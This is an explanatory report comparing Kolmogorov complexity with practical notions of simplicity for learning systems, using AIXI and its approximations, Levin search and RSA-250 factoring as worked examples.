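# Kolmogorov complexity and mechanistic simplicity: two ways to call a learning system simple

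## What "simple" can mean for a learning system

Kolmogorov complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces a given object and then stops. It is the standard mathematical measure of simplicity, and theorists apply it to hypotheses, physical laws and learning systems, which are programs whose behaviour changes as they take in data. When engineers call a system simple, they usually mean that it has few parts, that it runs on the available hardware, and that somebody can work out how to build it. Systems are often simple in one sense but not the other. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, fits in a single formula, but no computer can run it. A trained language model answers within seconds, though it can fill terabytes of storage.

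The difference matters because people draw conclusions from the simplicity of intelligence, such as how soon machines will be intelligent. Those conclusions can depend on which sense of "simple" the argument uses.

### Kolmogorov complexity

A one-line program can print a string of a million binary digits that repeats 01 half a million times. If the million digits come from tosses of a fair coin instead, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will print them, so one can do little better than a print command followed by all the digits. Such a string is usually called incompressible, as in *Kolmogorov Complexity*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong.

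*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x as K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where U is a fixed universal computer, p is a program for it and |p| is the program's length in bits. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that each one encodes where it ends. This definition explains why coin tosses are hard to compress. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ self-delimiting programs of n − c bits or fewer, so at most one string in 2ᶜ has a program that saves c bits. For a saving of 20 bits, that is at most about one string in a million.

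How random a string looks is a poor guide to its Kolmogorov complexity, K. The binary digits of π/4 look like noise, yet a short program can compute any number of them.

An object's K depends on which universal computer is used as the reference machine. By the invariance theorem, for any two reference machines U₁ and U₂ there is a constant C such that every object's K on one machine differs from its K on the other by at most C. The proof is that any program for U₁ will run on U₂ if it is preceded by an interpreter for U₁ written in the language of U₂. This adds only the interpreter's length, which doesn't depend on the object. The same construction works in the other direction, so C is the length of the longer interpreter.

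How useful the theorem is depends on the size of the object. An interpreter of a few thousand bits matters little when the object is a file of billions of bits, but it is much longer than a formula of a few hundred. The theorem even permits a reference machine with a built-in instruction for AIXI, on which AIXI's program would be very short. The same difficulty affects the universal prior, which halves a hypothesis's probability with each extra bit of program length. Its defenders reply that priors from different machines converge as data accumulate. They answer the separate objection that nobody can compute the prior by pointing to computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these replies are in tension, because the computable approximations do not always converge.

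K can't be computed either. The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x). One can lower this bound by running all the shorter programs, a few steps each in turn, and updating it whenever one halts with x as its output. But one can't always tell when the bound has reached K(x), because a shorter program may still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will ever halt.

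No program can compute K for every string, and the proof is by contradiction. Suppose one could. Then a slightly longer program, of a few thousand bits say, could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose K exceeds a million. But a K above a million means that no program that short can print the string. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which has a similar proof, shows that a fixed set of consistent axioms cannot prove, of any particular string, that its K lies above a certain limit. So although the million coin tosses are almost certainly incompressible, we should not expect a proof. For real systems, every figure for K is an upper bound, the size of some program that somebody has written.

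### Rule, trained system and function

Calling a learning system simple can mean that its learning rule is simple, that the trained system the rule produces is simple, or that the function the trained system computes is simple. The learning rule is the procedure that changes the system in response to data. The function is the mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of how the system computes it.

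The size of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, depends heavily on which of these one measures. As Finzi and colleagues point out, it uses no human games. It learns from the rules of the game and a reinforcement learning algorithm, both short to describe, and the resulting networks are large and play at a superhuman level. But the K of such a network is much smaller than its file, because a program containing the learning rule, the rules of the game and the random seed can carry out the whole training and print the finished weights. In general, the K of a trained system is at most the K of its learning rule, plus that of its data, plus that of any random choices made during training, plus a constant. AlphaZero generates its own data through self-play, so the data term is close to zero.

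Deterministic computation adds almost nothing to K, so by that measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing in training. Finzi and colleagues regard this as a paradox and think K plainly fails to capture what matters. They propose instead to measure the structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complexity and Intelligence*, had accepted the same consequence and warned readers that "complexity" in this sense has nothing to do with the number of wheels and gears in a thing, which is what most people picture when they hear the word. In one example, a program simulates an evolutionary tournament among 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. However intricate the winner's biology, its K is no greater than that of the program that set up the tournament. He also puts the K of the universe at around 500 bits, the supposed length of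 its physical laws, and that of the Earth alone far higher, because a program that prints only the Earth must also specify where in the universe to find it.

The function a trained system computes can be even simpler than the system itself. The function's K is the length of the shortest program that computes it by any method, so the trained network gives only an upper bound. Suppose someone randomly reorders the 1,000 units in one layer of a network, moving their connections with them. The outputs stay the same, but the file gains about 8,500 bits of arbitrary information, the number needed to specify one ordering out of all the possible ones.

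### Four counts, and a 250-digit number

Program length is only one measure of a learning system's simplicity. Others are the time and memory the system needs to run, the effort needed to find its design, and the number of distinct parts it has. A loop that repeats a billion times counts as one part, whereas a composite system contains many specialised procedures.

In this report, mechanistic simplicity means that a system takes few resources to run, takes few resources to find, and has few parts. The phrase has no standard definition, and no theorem like the invariance theorem supports it. The number of parts in particular depends on how one divides the system. A design can also do well on one of these three measures and badly on another, in which case it is better to specify the measure than to argue over whether the design is simple.

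Factoring separates all four. RSA-250 is a number of 250 decimal digits, the product of two primes of 125 digits each. It belongs to a list of challenge numbers that the company RSA Data Security began to publish in 1991, to encourage work on the problem that protects RSA encryption. The most obvious way to factor it is trial division, which in the programming language Python looks like this:

```
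d = 2
while N % d != 0:
    d = d + 1
print(d, N // d)
```

The program is fewer than sixty characters long, or about 430 bits. It has one part, a loop, and finding it takes almost no search because it does little more than restate what a factor is. But the smaller prime of RSA-250 is about 3.3 × 10¹²⁴, so the loop would need on the order of 10¹²⁵ steps. At a billion divisions a second, that would take about 10¹⁰⁸ years.

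The number field sieve does the same job using an old observation about squares. Dividing 10² by 91 leaves a remainder of 9, which is 3². So 91 must divide (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), which gives its factors, 7 and 13. For a 250-digit number, nobody will find such a pair of squares by luck, so the sieve has to assemble one from billions of fragments.

Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) describe the five steps in *Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm*. Polynomial selection finds two polynomials that share a root modulo N, which links two different number systems. Sieving searches for pairs of small integers that yield, in both systems, a number with only small prime factors. Filtering reduces the resulting table to a manageable size. Linear algebra finds a set of entries whose product contains every prime to an even power, so the product is a square in both systems.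 A final square-root step turns this into the equation between squares, which gives the factors.

Each step has its own algorithms, so the code is long. The open-source program CADO-NFS had 355,928 lines in March 2025, according to Coverity Scan's *cado-nfs*, including 42,821 for sieving and 15,723 for polynomial selection. These figures are loose upper bounds on the length of a fast factoring program. Gaudry, one of the developers, noted that macros had generated 80,000 of the 300,000 lines in an earlier count. The package also handles the discrete logarithm problem, and some of its techniques only save time. A bare sieve would be much shorter, though still far longer than four lines.

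In return, the sieve finishes. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues announced the two prime factors on 28 February 2020 in *Factorization of RSA-250*. The computation took roughly 2,700 core-years, with 2,450 for the sieving and 250 for the matrix. (A core-year is one processor core working for a year, here at 2.1 gigahertz.) According to UC San Diego, the work ran on tens of thousands of machines. The total is about 2 × 10²⁰ clock ticks, compared with 10¹²⁵ steps for trial division.

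The gap between trial division and the sieve widens as N grows. Ten more digits multiply the work of trial division by 100,000. When Hall asked about RSA-260 in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, estimated that the sieve's work would grow by a factor of roughly three. This happens because the time for trial division grows exponentially in half the logarithm of N, while the main term in the sieve's exponent is the cube root of that logarithm, multiplied by a slowly growing factor.

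A method can also become cheaper to run without changing. In the Slovak news report *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo describes how Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Lu ran the same sieve on graphics processors, which took about 4,900 processor-days and cost an estimated $414,000. AI coding agents helped to write and tune the code. Sixteen days later, Weis (2026, *RSA-896*) factored an 896-bit (270-digit) number with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. According to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*, this was still the public record on 1 December, and the year's records came from faster engineering rather than new mathematics.

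Search cost is the hardest of the four to quantify, because the search took place in the past and in people's heads. The University of Washington course page *A bit of factoring history* gives some idea of it. In 1971, factoring a 41-digit number was big news. In 1994, a team factored a 129-digit number with 1,600 computers over eight months, and a 250-digit number would take 100 million times as long by the same method. Faster hardware and years of number theory and programming together closed that gap, and the programming continues. Open Hub's *cado nfs* lists 633 changes to the factoring software CADO-NFS by six contributors in the year to December 2025.

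### Easy to describe, hard to construct

A computer can multiply the two primes of RSA-250 in well under a millisecond. No published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product, N, at anything like that speed, although nobody has proved that no such method exists. K does not capture this difference. Any program that multiplies can be turned into one that factors by adding a few lines that try every pair of factors in order, multiply them, and stop when the product matches. The K of factoring is therefore at most the K of multiplication plus a small constant, and the same construction works in the other direction. The primes and N also have the same K to within a constant, because each can be computed from the other. Finzi and colleagues list this symmetry among the ways K departs from practice, since much of cryptography depends on functions that are easy to compute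 one way and hard the other.

It follows that a thing can be easy to describe and very hard to construct. "The smaller prime factor of RSA-250" picks out exactly one number, and anyone who had the challenge number could give that description. Writing down the 125 digits had to wait until 2020. The reverse happens too. A million coin tosses are trivial to produce and have about as high a K as a million bits can have, and a few million random changes to Yudkowsky's simulated biology would send its K shooting up without improving a single organism. A proof that some short program is highly intelligent would therefore establish that the program exists, and would leave its running time and the labour of finding it entirely open. (Levin complexity, a variant of K that adds the logarithm of running time to program length, repairs part of this.)

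A single expression can also combine program length and running time. On 5 December 2010, Anna Salamon posted a question on LessWrong titled *Help request: What is the Kolmogorov complexity of computable approximations to AIXI?* Salamon was writing a paper on how simple intelligence is and what that implies for forecasts about AI, and wanted a number. Salamon defined k(x, y) as the length of the shortest program that reaches an intelligence of at least x within y steps of computation. The measure of intelligence was a score devised by the AI researcher Shane Legg. It is a system's average success at reaching goals across all the programs that might be generating its surroundings, with simpler programs counting for more. With some caveats, Salamon expected k to be fairly small for any level of intelligence that a program can reach, provided y has no limit.

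More computation never makes k larger, since every program that met the smaller budget also meets the bigger one. Factoring shows how steeply k might rise as the budget shrinks. With a budget of 10¹²⁵ steps, trial division can factor 250-digit numbers, so k is at most 430 bits. With 10²¹ steps, trial division is too slow, and the shortest method anyone has demonstrated is the sieve, whose program length nobody has minimised. Whether intelligence behaves like factoring in this respect is a separate question. k also leaves out the difficulty of finding the program, which was considerable for the sieve. The subject therefore comes down to two questions: how much longer must the shortest program for a given level of intelligence become as the budget y shrinks from unlimited to what a real computer can supply, and how hard is that program to find?

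## AIXI and the programs that approximate it

AIXI is a very short definition of general intelligence that assumes unlimited computation. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in March 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting any sequence with the rule from decision theory that picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run AIXI, but several programs approximate it, and they give a first idea of how Salamon's k(x, y) changes as the computing budget y decreases from infinity.

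### Solomonoff's universal prior

Solomonoff's method predicts the next bit of a string by using every program that could have printed the string so far, with more weight on the shorter ones. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter writes the prior as

```
ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),  over all programs p whose output U(p) begins with x
```

Here x is the string so far, U is the reference machine, and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. The sum leaves out duplicate programs that differ only in bits that U never reads. ξ(x) is also the probability that U prints output starting with x when its input bits are tosses of a fair coin, because a particular program p then turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)).

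The probability that the next bit is a 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end. Suppose x is 01 repeated fifty times, a 20-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 45-bit program prints 01 fifty times and then only ones. The shorter program has 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times the weight of the longer one, so it dominates the prediction. But the longer program stays in the sum, and if the next bit is a 1, the shorter one drops out.

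Solomonoff proved that this works for any source a computer can simulate. If μ is the true source of the bits, the expected squared errors of all the predictions, summed over the whole infinite sequence, are at most ½ ln 2 × K(μ) plus a constant. For a source with a K of 1,000 bits, that is about 350. Because the sum is finite, the expected errors must shrink to zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities. The predictor needs no prior information about μ except that it is computable.

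The prior itself is uncomputable for the same reason as K. The total weight of the programs that have printed x so far rises towards ξ(x), but a program that is still running may print x later. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) determined how uncomputable the different versions of the prior are. The normalised version, whose probabilities add up to one, is limit computable, which means that a program can print an endless series of estimates that converges on the right value, though nobody can tell from the estimates how close they are.

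### AIXI

AIXI extends the method to an agent that acts. Time runs in cycles, and in each cycle the agent performs an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give its action at time t in one line, which looks like this if Q stands for the set of programs in the last sum:

```
aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{oₜrₜ} … max_{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ_{oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] · Σ_{q in Q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

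Q = { q : U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ }
```

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, the subscripts number the cycles, and m is how far ahead the agent plans. Each q is an environment program that takes in actions and prints observations and rewards. Q contains the programs that reproduce everything the agent has experienced and then print one particular future.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's prior again, adapted to environments that respond to actions, and gives the weight of one possible future. The square bracket is the total reward in that future. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from the horizon, one cycle at a time. In each cycle, the sum averages over what the environment might send, and the maximum selects the action with the best average. The argmax returns the first action of the best plan.

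Planning alone would take AIXI a lot of computation. A mouse in a maze with four possible moves and sixteen possible views of the walls has 64 combinations of move and view per cycle, so looking eight cycles ahead means considering 64⁸ futures, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. Each future requires its own sum over infinitely many programs.

That sum makes AIXI uncomputable too, and in a worse way than the prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that AIXI is in general not limit computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on its choice. Hutter had earlier thought that one could. But when two actions are equally good, the estimates of their values can keep overtaking each other forever, so the guesses never settle. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best avoids this problem, and Leike and Hutter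 proved that it is limit computable.

No program computes AIXI, so strictly speaking it has no Kolmogorov complexity, which complicates the common claim that its complexity is low. The formula that defines AIXI is short, but it doesn't give a way to compute what the agent does. Any claim about program length has to be about a computable version of AIXI.

The formula also ignores computation time, which Hutter illustrates with RSA encryption. Suppose AIXI has a public key N, the product of two large primes, and has to read a message encrypted with it. The decryption rule is short because N determines the primes, so AIXI needs very little data to learn it, even though applying it requires factoring N. Hutter calls this separation of data efficiency from time efficiency one of the key insights that allowed for an elegant theory.

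### AIXItl

AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, is named for its two limits, t steps of computation per cycle and l bits of program length. It runs every program within these limits and follows the one that claims the highest expected reward. It relies on the programs' own estimates because the true expected reward under ξ can't be computed. To keep a program from winning with an inflated estimate, Hutter admits only programs that come with a proof that their estimates are never too high.

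Hutter's nine steps come down to five:

1. Write out every string of a fixed length, l_P bits. Check whether each one is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its expected reward, and keep the programs that pass.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on the rest. If a program has not answered within t steps, its estimate for that cycle is zero.
4. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far. Each returns an action and an estimate.
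5. Perform the action with the highest estimate, take in the new observation and reward, and return to step 4.

Hutter proved that, by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a proof of l_P bits or fewer. The code hardly grows as the limits increase, because it only has to include the three limits as numbers. But each cycle takes time of order t·2ˡ.

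Suppose that t is a billion steps, or one second on a fast processor core. With l at 50 bits, about six characters of text, a single action would take some 36 million years. With l at 430 bits, the length of the four-line factoring program, it would take around 10¹²² years. The proof search comes on top of this and is usually much slower, because a proof about a program has to be longer than the program. With proofs of 1,000 bits, the search takes on the order of 10³⁰⁷ steps before the agent does anything. Hutter later found a way to remove the factor 2ˡ, but only by accepting an even larger fixed delay. (Levin search, a related method, also shares its time among all programs.)

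Informal estimates put AIXItl at about a page of code, or some 300 lines. At 40 characters a line, that is roughly 100,000 bits. So with an unlimited budget, k(x, y) is at most about 100,000 bits for any level of intelligence that a program with a suitable proof can reach.

Because AIXItl requires a proof, it may pass over programs that act well but cannot justify a high estimate in reasonable time. Hutter also points out that control can move to a different program in every cycle, so a program may have to continue a strategy that another one started.

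### Context trees and sampling

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW), often shortened to MC-AIXI-CTW, the first version of AIXI that does something useful on an ordinary computer. It replaces each of the two computationally demanding parts of the formula with a method that needs much less computation.

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaces the sum over all programs with a sum over context trees, which predict the next bit from the last few. Each tree branches on the most recent bit, then on the bit before it, and so on until a leaf, which gives the probability that the next bit is a 1. In one of the paper's examples, the history 1110 leads to a leaf where this probability is 0.3. Each leaf's probability is learned from counts. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed its context so far, the 1 has probability (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

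Simpler trees get more weight, as simpler programs do in Solomonoff's prior. The shape of the tree in the example takes five bits to write down, so its weight is 2⁻⁵. There are on the order of 2 to the power 2ᴰ possible trees of depth D, and most of the games used a depth of 96. But the trees share their branches, so the program can store one running average at each node, giving half the weight to ending the tree there and half to splitting further. Updating the sum over all the trees after a new bit then takes a number of steps proportional to D.

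To plan, the program samples possible futures instead of listing them all. It repeatedly simulates a future, drawing observations and rewards from the context trees, and records the total reward. Early in each simulation, it favours actions that earned high rewards in earlier simulations, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Later in the simulation, it chooses actions at random. After a few hundred or a few thousand simulations, it takes the action with the highest average total reward.

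Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small games without telling it the rules. It took many random actions while learning, then played 5,000 cycles with none. The table gives the experience and computing time the agent needed for near-optimal play, and its average reward per cycle.

| Game | Rewards | Cycles of experience | Seconds per move | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 1 at the goal | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
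| Cheese maze | 10 for cheese, −1 per move, −10 for hitting a wall | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 10 for gold, −100 for the tiger, −1 for listening at the doors | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 30 for gold; the agent must stand up first | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 1 at one corner | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2 for a win, 1 for a draw, −2 for a loss, −3 for an illegal move | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
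| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | chips won or lost | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the best possible average against a perfect opponent is 1/18, or 0.056, so the agent had effectively solved the game. Its tic-tac-toe score is about what an agent would earn by winning every game in three or four moves, but its opponent moved at random. Across these games the agent matched or beat two earlier general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ. Most of the games needed little planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the planner with a simpler one that doesn't build a tree of possible futures, the score fell sharply only in extended tiger, from 3.97 to −0.97.

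The hardest test was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it never learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It also behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

That fits with how little of its past the agent could use. One cycle of Pacman takes 26 bits to record, so 96 bits cover fewer than four cycles. A deeper tree would reach further back, but the number of contexts can double with each extra bit, and every leaf needs its own counts. Veness and colleagues name this as the agent's first limitation. The agent does badly wherever a tree of limited depth predicts badly, and they thought it was unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound. Veness has also agreed with a tester that it could not tell two faces apart in photographs. Veness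 thinks more computing power would improve the agent a good deal but would never bring it near the full power of Solomonoff induction. Unless the data has a very simple structure, the agent does little better than learning by rote.

The compiled program takes up about three megabytes, mostly mathematical libraries, so its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 24 million bits. AIXItl has far shorter code, but to be sure of matching a program of that size, it would have to run 2 to the power of 24 million candidates, a number with more than seven million digits.

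### Later approximations

Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, a set of demonstrations that run in a web browser, includes several variants of AIXI that simplify the sum over environments in other ways. One acts on the simplest environment that the evidence has not yet ruled out. It fails when the environment is partly random, because it drops a hypothesis only when its probability is exactly zero. Another uses Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. The demonstrations rank a small set of environments by a measure of simplicity other than K, which neither agent computes.

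A neural network can instead be trained on samples from Solomonoff's prior. Running random programs produces these samples, because ξ(x) is the probability that a random program prints x. A network that learns to predict them well has to come close to Solomonoff's predictions. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind, among them Hutter and Veness, trained transformers and older recurrent networks on such samples, with limits on how long each program could run. Larger networks did better, and what they learned partly carried over to sequences from other kinds of source. Most of the computation happens during training, and each prediction afterwards takes little. However, the network can only approximate the time-limited prior, and Legg has proved that no short computable predictor can be as general as Solomonoff's.

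### One rule or countless programs?

In *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, DragonGod (2022) denies that AIXI and its approximations are compact, even if their Kolmogorov complexity is low. By "compact" DragonGod mostly means non-composite, so a compact intelligence would use one general method for every kind of problem rather than an ensemble of narrow ones. DragonGod gives no argument about AIXI in particular, but one is easy to construct.

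DragonGod suggests that an ensemble intelligence might be an algorithm for selecting narrow optimisers to suit the problem. AIXI fits this description in that it predicts by summing over countless programs, most of them useful for very little. After a few games of chess, nearly all the weight is on programs that contain the rules of chess, so those programs largely determine its predictions. AIXItl fits even better because it selects a program in every cycle.

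On the other hand, a loop generates these programs by counting through all strings of bits, so nobody has to write them, and a single rule weights or selects them. Since a loop counts as one part, AIXItl has about as many parts as appear in its page of code. Trial division is also a loop, and nobody would call that algorithm composite. The comparison is imperfect because the divisors all go through the same test, while the programs in AIXI's sum do different things. But in AIXI itself those programs are only models. Each one describes the agent's whole environment rather than one domain within it, and a single planner makes all the choices.

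I think the disagreement mostly goes away if we separate the learning rule from the trained system. Veness and colleagues used the same code for tic-tac-toe, poker and Pacman, apart from a few settings such as the depth of the trees, but it grew different trees each time. So the rule is not composite, though a system that had learned many games might be. One commenter on DragonGod's essay proposed a category for this case, an intelligence that needs special-purpose processes but can generate them as required. The commenter distinguished it from an ensemble limited to the processes it already has. DragonGod replied that the essay had meant the kind that can generate new processes.

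The distinction affects what to expect from improvements. DragonGod argued that if intelligence is an ensemble, improvement in one domain does little for the others, so AI would advance more slowly. The commenter answered that improving whatever generates the specialised processes would help in every domain. DragonGod agreed that such improvements are possible, but expected them to help the system learn new domains faster more than they raised its accuracy in old ones. A faster way of searching through programs would help AIXItl in every domain, which supports the commenter.

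AIXI is weak evidence for either side because DragonGod counts only efficient methods as general optimisers, which excludes AIXI regardless of how many parts it has. Hutter rejects, in theory, the idea that intelligence is too complicated for a few formulas, but he agrees that a practical system should have special-purpose algorithms from the start to reduce computation.

### The choice of reference machine

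All these formulas contain the reference machine U. Changing U changes the number of prediction errors by at most a constant, but it can make an AIXI agent behave arbitrarily badly. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* by constructing reference machines that cause such behavior. Hutter had originally written that AIXI depends on U only slightly.

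Their main example is the dogmatic prior. It is built around a computable policy π, a rule that gives an action for every history, and any such policy will do, even "do nothing". The prior gives a weight of ½ to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. It gives a weight of ε/2, where ε is small, to the ordinary mixture ξ. While the agent follows π, both make identical predictions, so no evidence can shift the balance between them, and the punishing environment keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε). With rewards between 0 and 1, departing from π is then worth less than ε, so AIXI will follow π for as long as the expected reward from doing so is more than ε.

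With ε at 0.01, the agent is about 99 per cent sure of the punishment, and it never learns that the threat is empty because it would have to risk the punishment to find out. A predictor doesn't have this problem, because the next bit arrives whatever it predicts. Suppose π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. An AIXI with this prior would follow π and get one third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get about half.

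This undermines the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, the one Salamon used, also weights environments by their program length on some reference machine. AIXI gets the top score if it and the measure use the same machine. If they use different machines, AIXI can score close to the minimum. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum for some choice of the measure's machine. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, concludes that claims about how well software will perform mean little unless one also specifies the hardware that interprets it and the environment that determines whether it succeeds.

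Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that would rule out machines like these. One proposal is to require that the machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with only a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter object that this merely moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine, and Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), repeats the point. Leike and Hutter's figures also suggest that a limit on interpreter length would exclude elaborate dogmas more easily than simple ones. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The interpreter in the other direction has to contain a description of π, but a policy such as "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe.

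Bennett's *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) takes the objection further. If a language can have a word for everything, every behaviour can be described in one word and all behaviours are equally simple. Simplicity therefore depends on having a limited vocabulary. Bennett explains why simple theories predict so well in practice by appealing to "weakness". A weak rule excludes as little as possible while still fitting the data. Evolution and engineers both tend to produce vocabularies in which weak rules are short, so short rules generalise, but only because they are weak. In Bennett's earlier experiments, choosing the weakest rule instead of the shortest improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent. The argument assumes that all tasks in its formal framework are equally likely. A defender of Solomonoff's prior would reject that assumption, since the prior is meant to make some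 possibilities more likely than others.

Even with a bad prior, an agent's performance approaches the optimum in an environment where every mistake is recoverable, provided the agent plans far enough ahead. An agent that looks only one cycle ahead isn't deterred by the prospect of lifelong punishment, and AIXI with that horizon succeeds at predicting sequences.

The most direct remedy is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds bursts of exploration whenever the agent expects to learn enough from them. Its average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whichever reference machine it uses. However, it must sometimes take actions that it already expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can meet it by entering a trap, where no action makes any difference and every action is therefore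 optimal.

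## Universal search: the short program that tries all others

AIXItl gives each of its programs the same number of steps. In 1973, long before AIXI, the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a search that favours short programs by halving a program's share of time for every extra bit of length. Levin search is itself a short program, and for any problem whose answers are quick to check, it is as fast as the best possible method, up to a constant factor. This suggests that a fast method need not be long, though how strongly it does so depends on the size of the constant.

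### Levin search

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the problems that Levin search can solve. Given a function g that is quick to compute and a value x, the task is to find some y such that g(y) = x. In factoring, x is the number to be factored, y is a pair of numbers, and g multiplies them. The search runs all programs in parallel, giving each program of l bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time, and stops when one of them prints a correct answer. It has to check every output because an arbitrary program can print anything.

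On a single processor the search proceeds in phases, as in this version adapted from Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*:

```
T = 2
repeat:
    for every program p of at most log2(T) bits:
        run p for T / 2^length(p) steps
        if its output passes the check, print it and stop
    T = 2 * T
```

The programs are self-delimiting, so their shares add up to at most 1 and a phase takes at most T steps. Suppose that a program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It gets enough time in the first phase where T is at least 2ˡ × t. Since T doubles with each phase, T is then less than 2 × 2ˡ × t, and the earlier phases together take less time than this one. The whole search therefore takes less than 4 × 2ˡ × t steps, or roughly 2ˡ times as long as that program takes.

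For a program that needs a million steps, length determines whether the search is practical. If the program is 40 bits long, the search takes about 10¹⁸ steps, which is half a per cent of the work that went into factoring RSA-250. If it is 100 bits long, the search takes about 10³⁶ steps. A machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe.

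Real learning programs are much longer. The code that trains a small language model can fit in several thousand bytes (a later section describes a 200-line example). At 4,000 bytes, or 32,000 bits, the factor 2ˡ is about 10⁹⁶³³, so large that the program's own running time hardly matters, whether it is a million steps or 10²⁰. Compressing the code to a quarter of its size would still leave a factor of 10²⁴⁰⁸.

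Levin search is optimal in the sense that this factor does not depend on the size of the problem. Any faster method, including a better way of searching, is itself one of the programs on the list, so Levin search is slower by at most a constant factor.

Factoring shows how weak that guarantee is. Suppose the number field sieve were written as a 100,000-bit program. Levin search would also try programs that just contain the smaller prime and print it. For RSA-250, such a program has little more than 415 bits, so the search would reach it, after at least 10¹²⁵ steps, long before it ran the first step of the sieve. The sieve would produce the factors first only if the number had more than about 200,000 bits, or 60,000 decimal digits. By the usual estimate, the sieve alone would then need some 10²²⁴ steps.

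### Levin complexity

Levin complexity, written Kt, puts a program's length and its running time into one number:

```
Kt(x) = min { |p| + log2(t) : U(p) prints x within t steps }
```

Kt(x) is the logarithm of the number of steps Levin search needs, up to a constant. Silva (2026) notes in *The program is still there* that the search finds a program for x in at most a constant times 2 to the power Kt(x) steps. Unlike K, Kt is computable. A program that contains x and prints it sets an upper limit on Kt(x), so only finitely many combinations of program and running time can do better, and one can try them all.

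Under this definition, doubling the running time adds one bit. A million steps add about 20 bits and 10¹⁸ steps add only about 60, as much as seven or eight characters of code. Liu and Pass (2021), in *On the Possibility of Basing Cryptography on EXP ≠ BPP*, explain that Levin wanted a measure that didn't require choosing a time limit in advance, and that he used the logarithm of time so that any reasonably fast computation would add few bits.

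Kt can also be low for strings that take impractically long to compute. Liu and Pass give the example of an n-bit string printed by a program of n/10 bits that runs for 2 to the power n/10 steps. If n is 1,000, the program has 100 bits and the string has a Kt of at most 200, which makes it highly compressible. At a billion steps a second, the program would take 4 × 10¹³ years to run.

Length plus log time ranks the two factoring methods just as badly. Trial division has 430 bits of code and would need 10¹²⁵ steps to factor RSA-250, which add 415 bits, for a total of 845. The sieve's 2 × 10²⁰ clock ticks add only 67 bits, but its code adds the 100,000 bits assumed above. The measure therefore rates trial division as much simpler, even though only the sieve has factored the number. Because the measure counts only the logarithm of time, the 10³⁰⁷ steps of AIXItl's proof search would likewise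 add only about 1,020 bits to its page of code.

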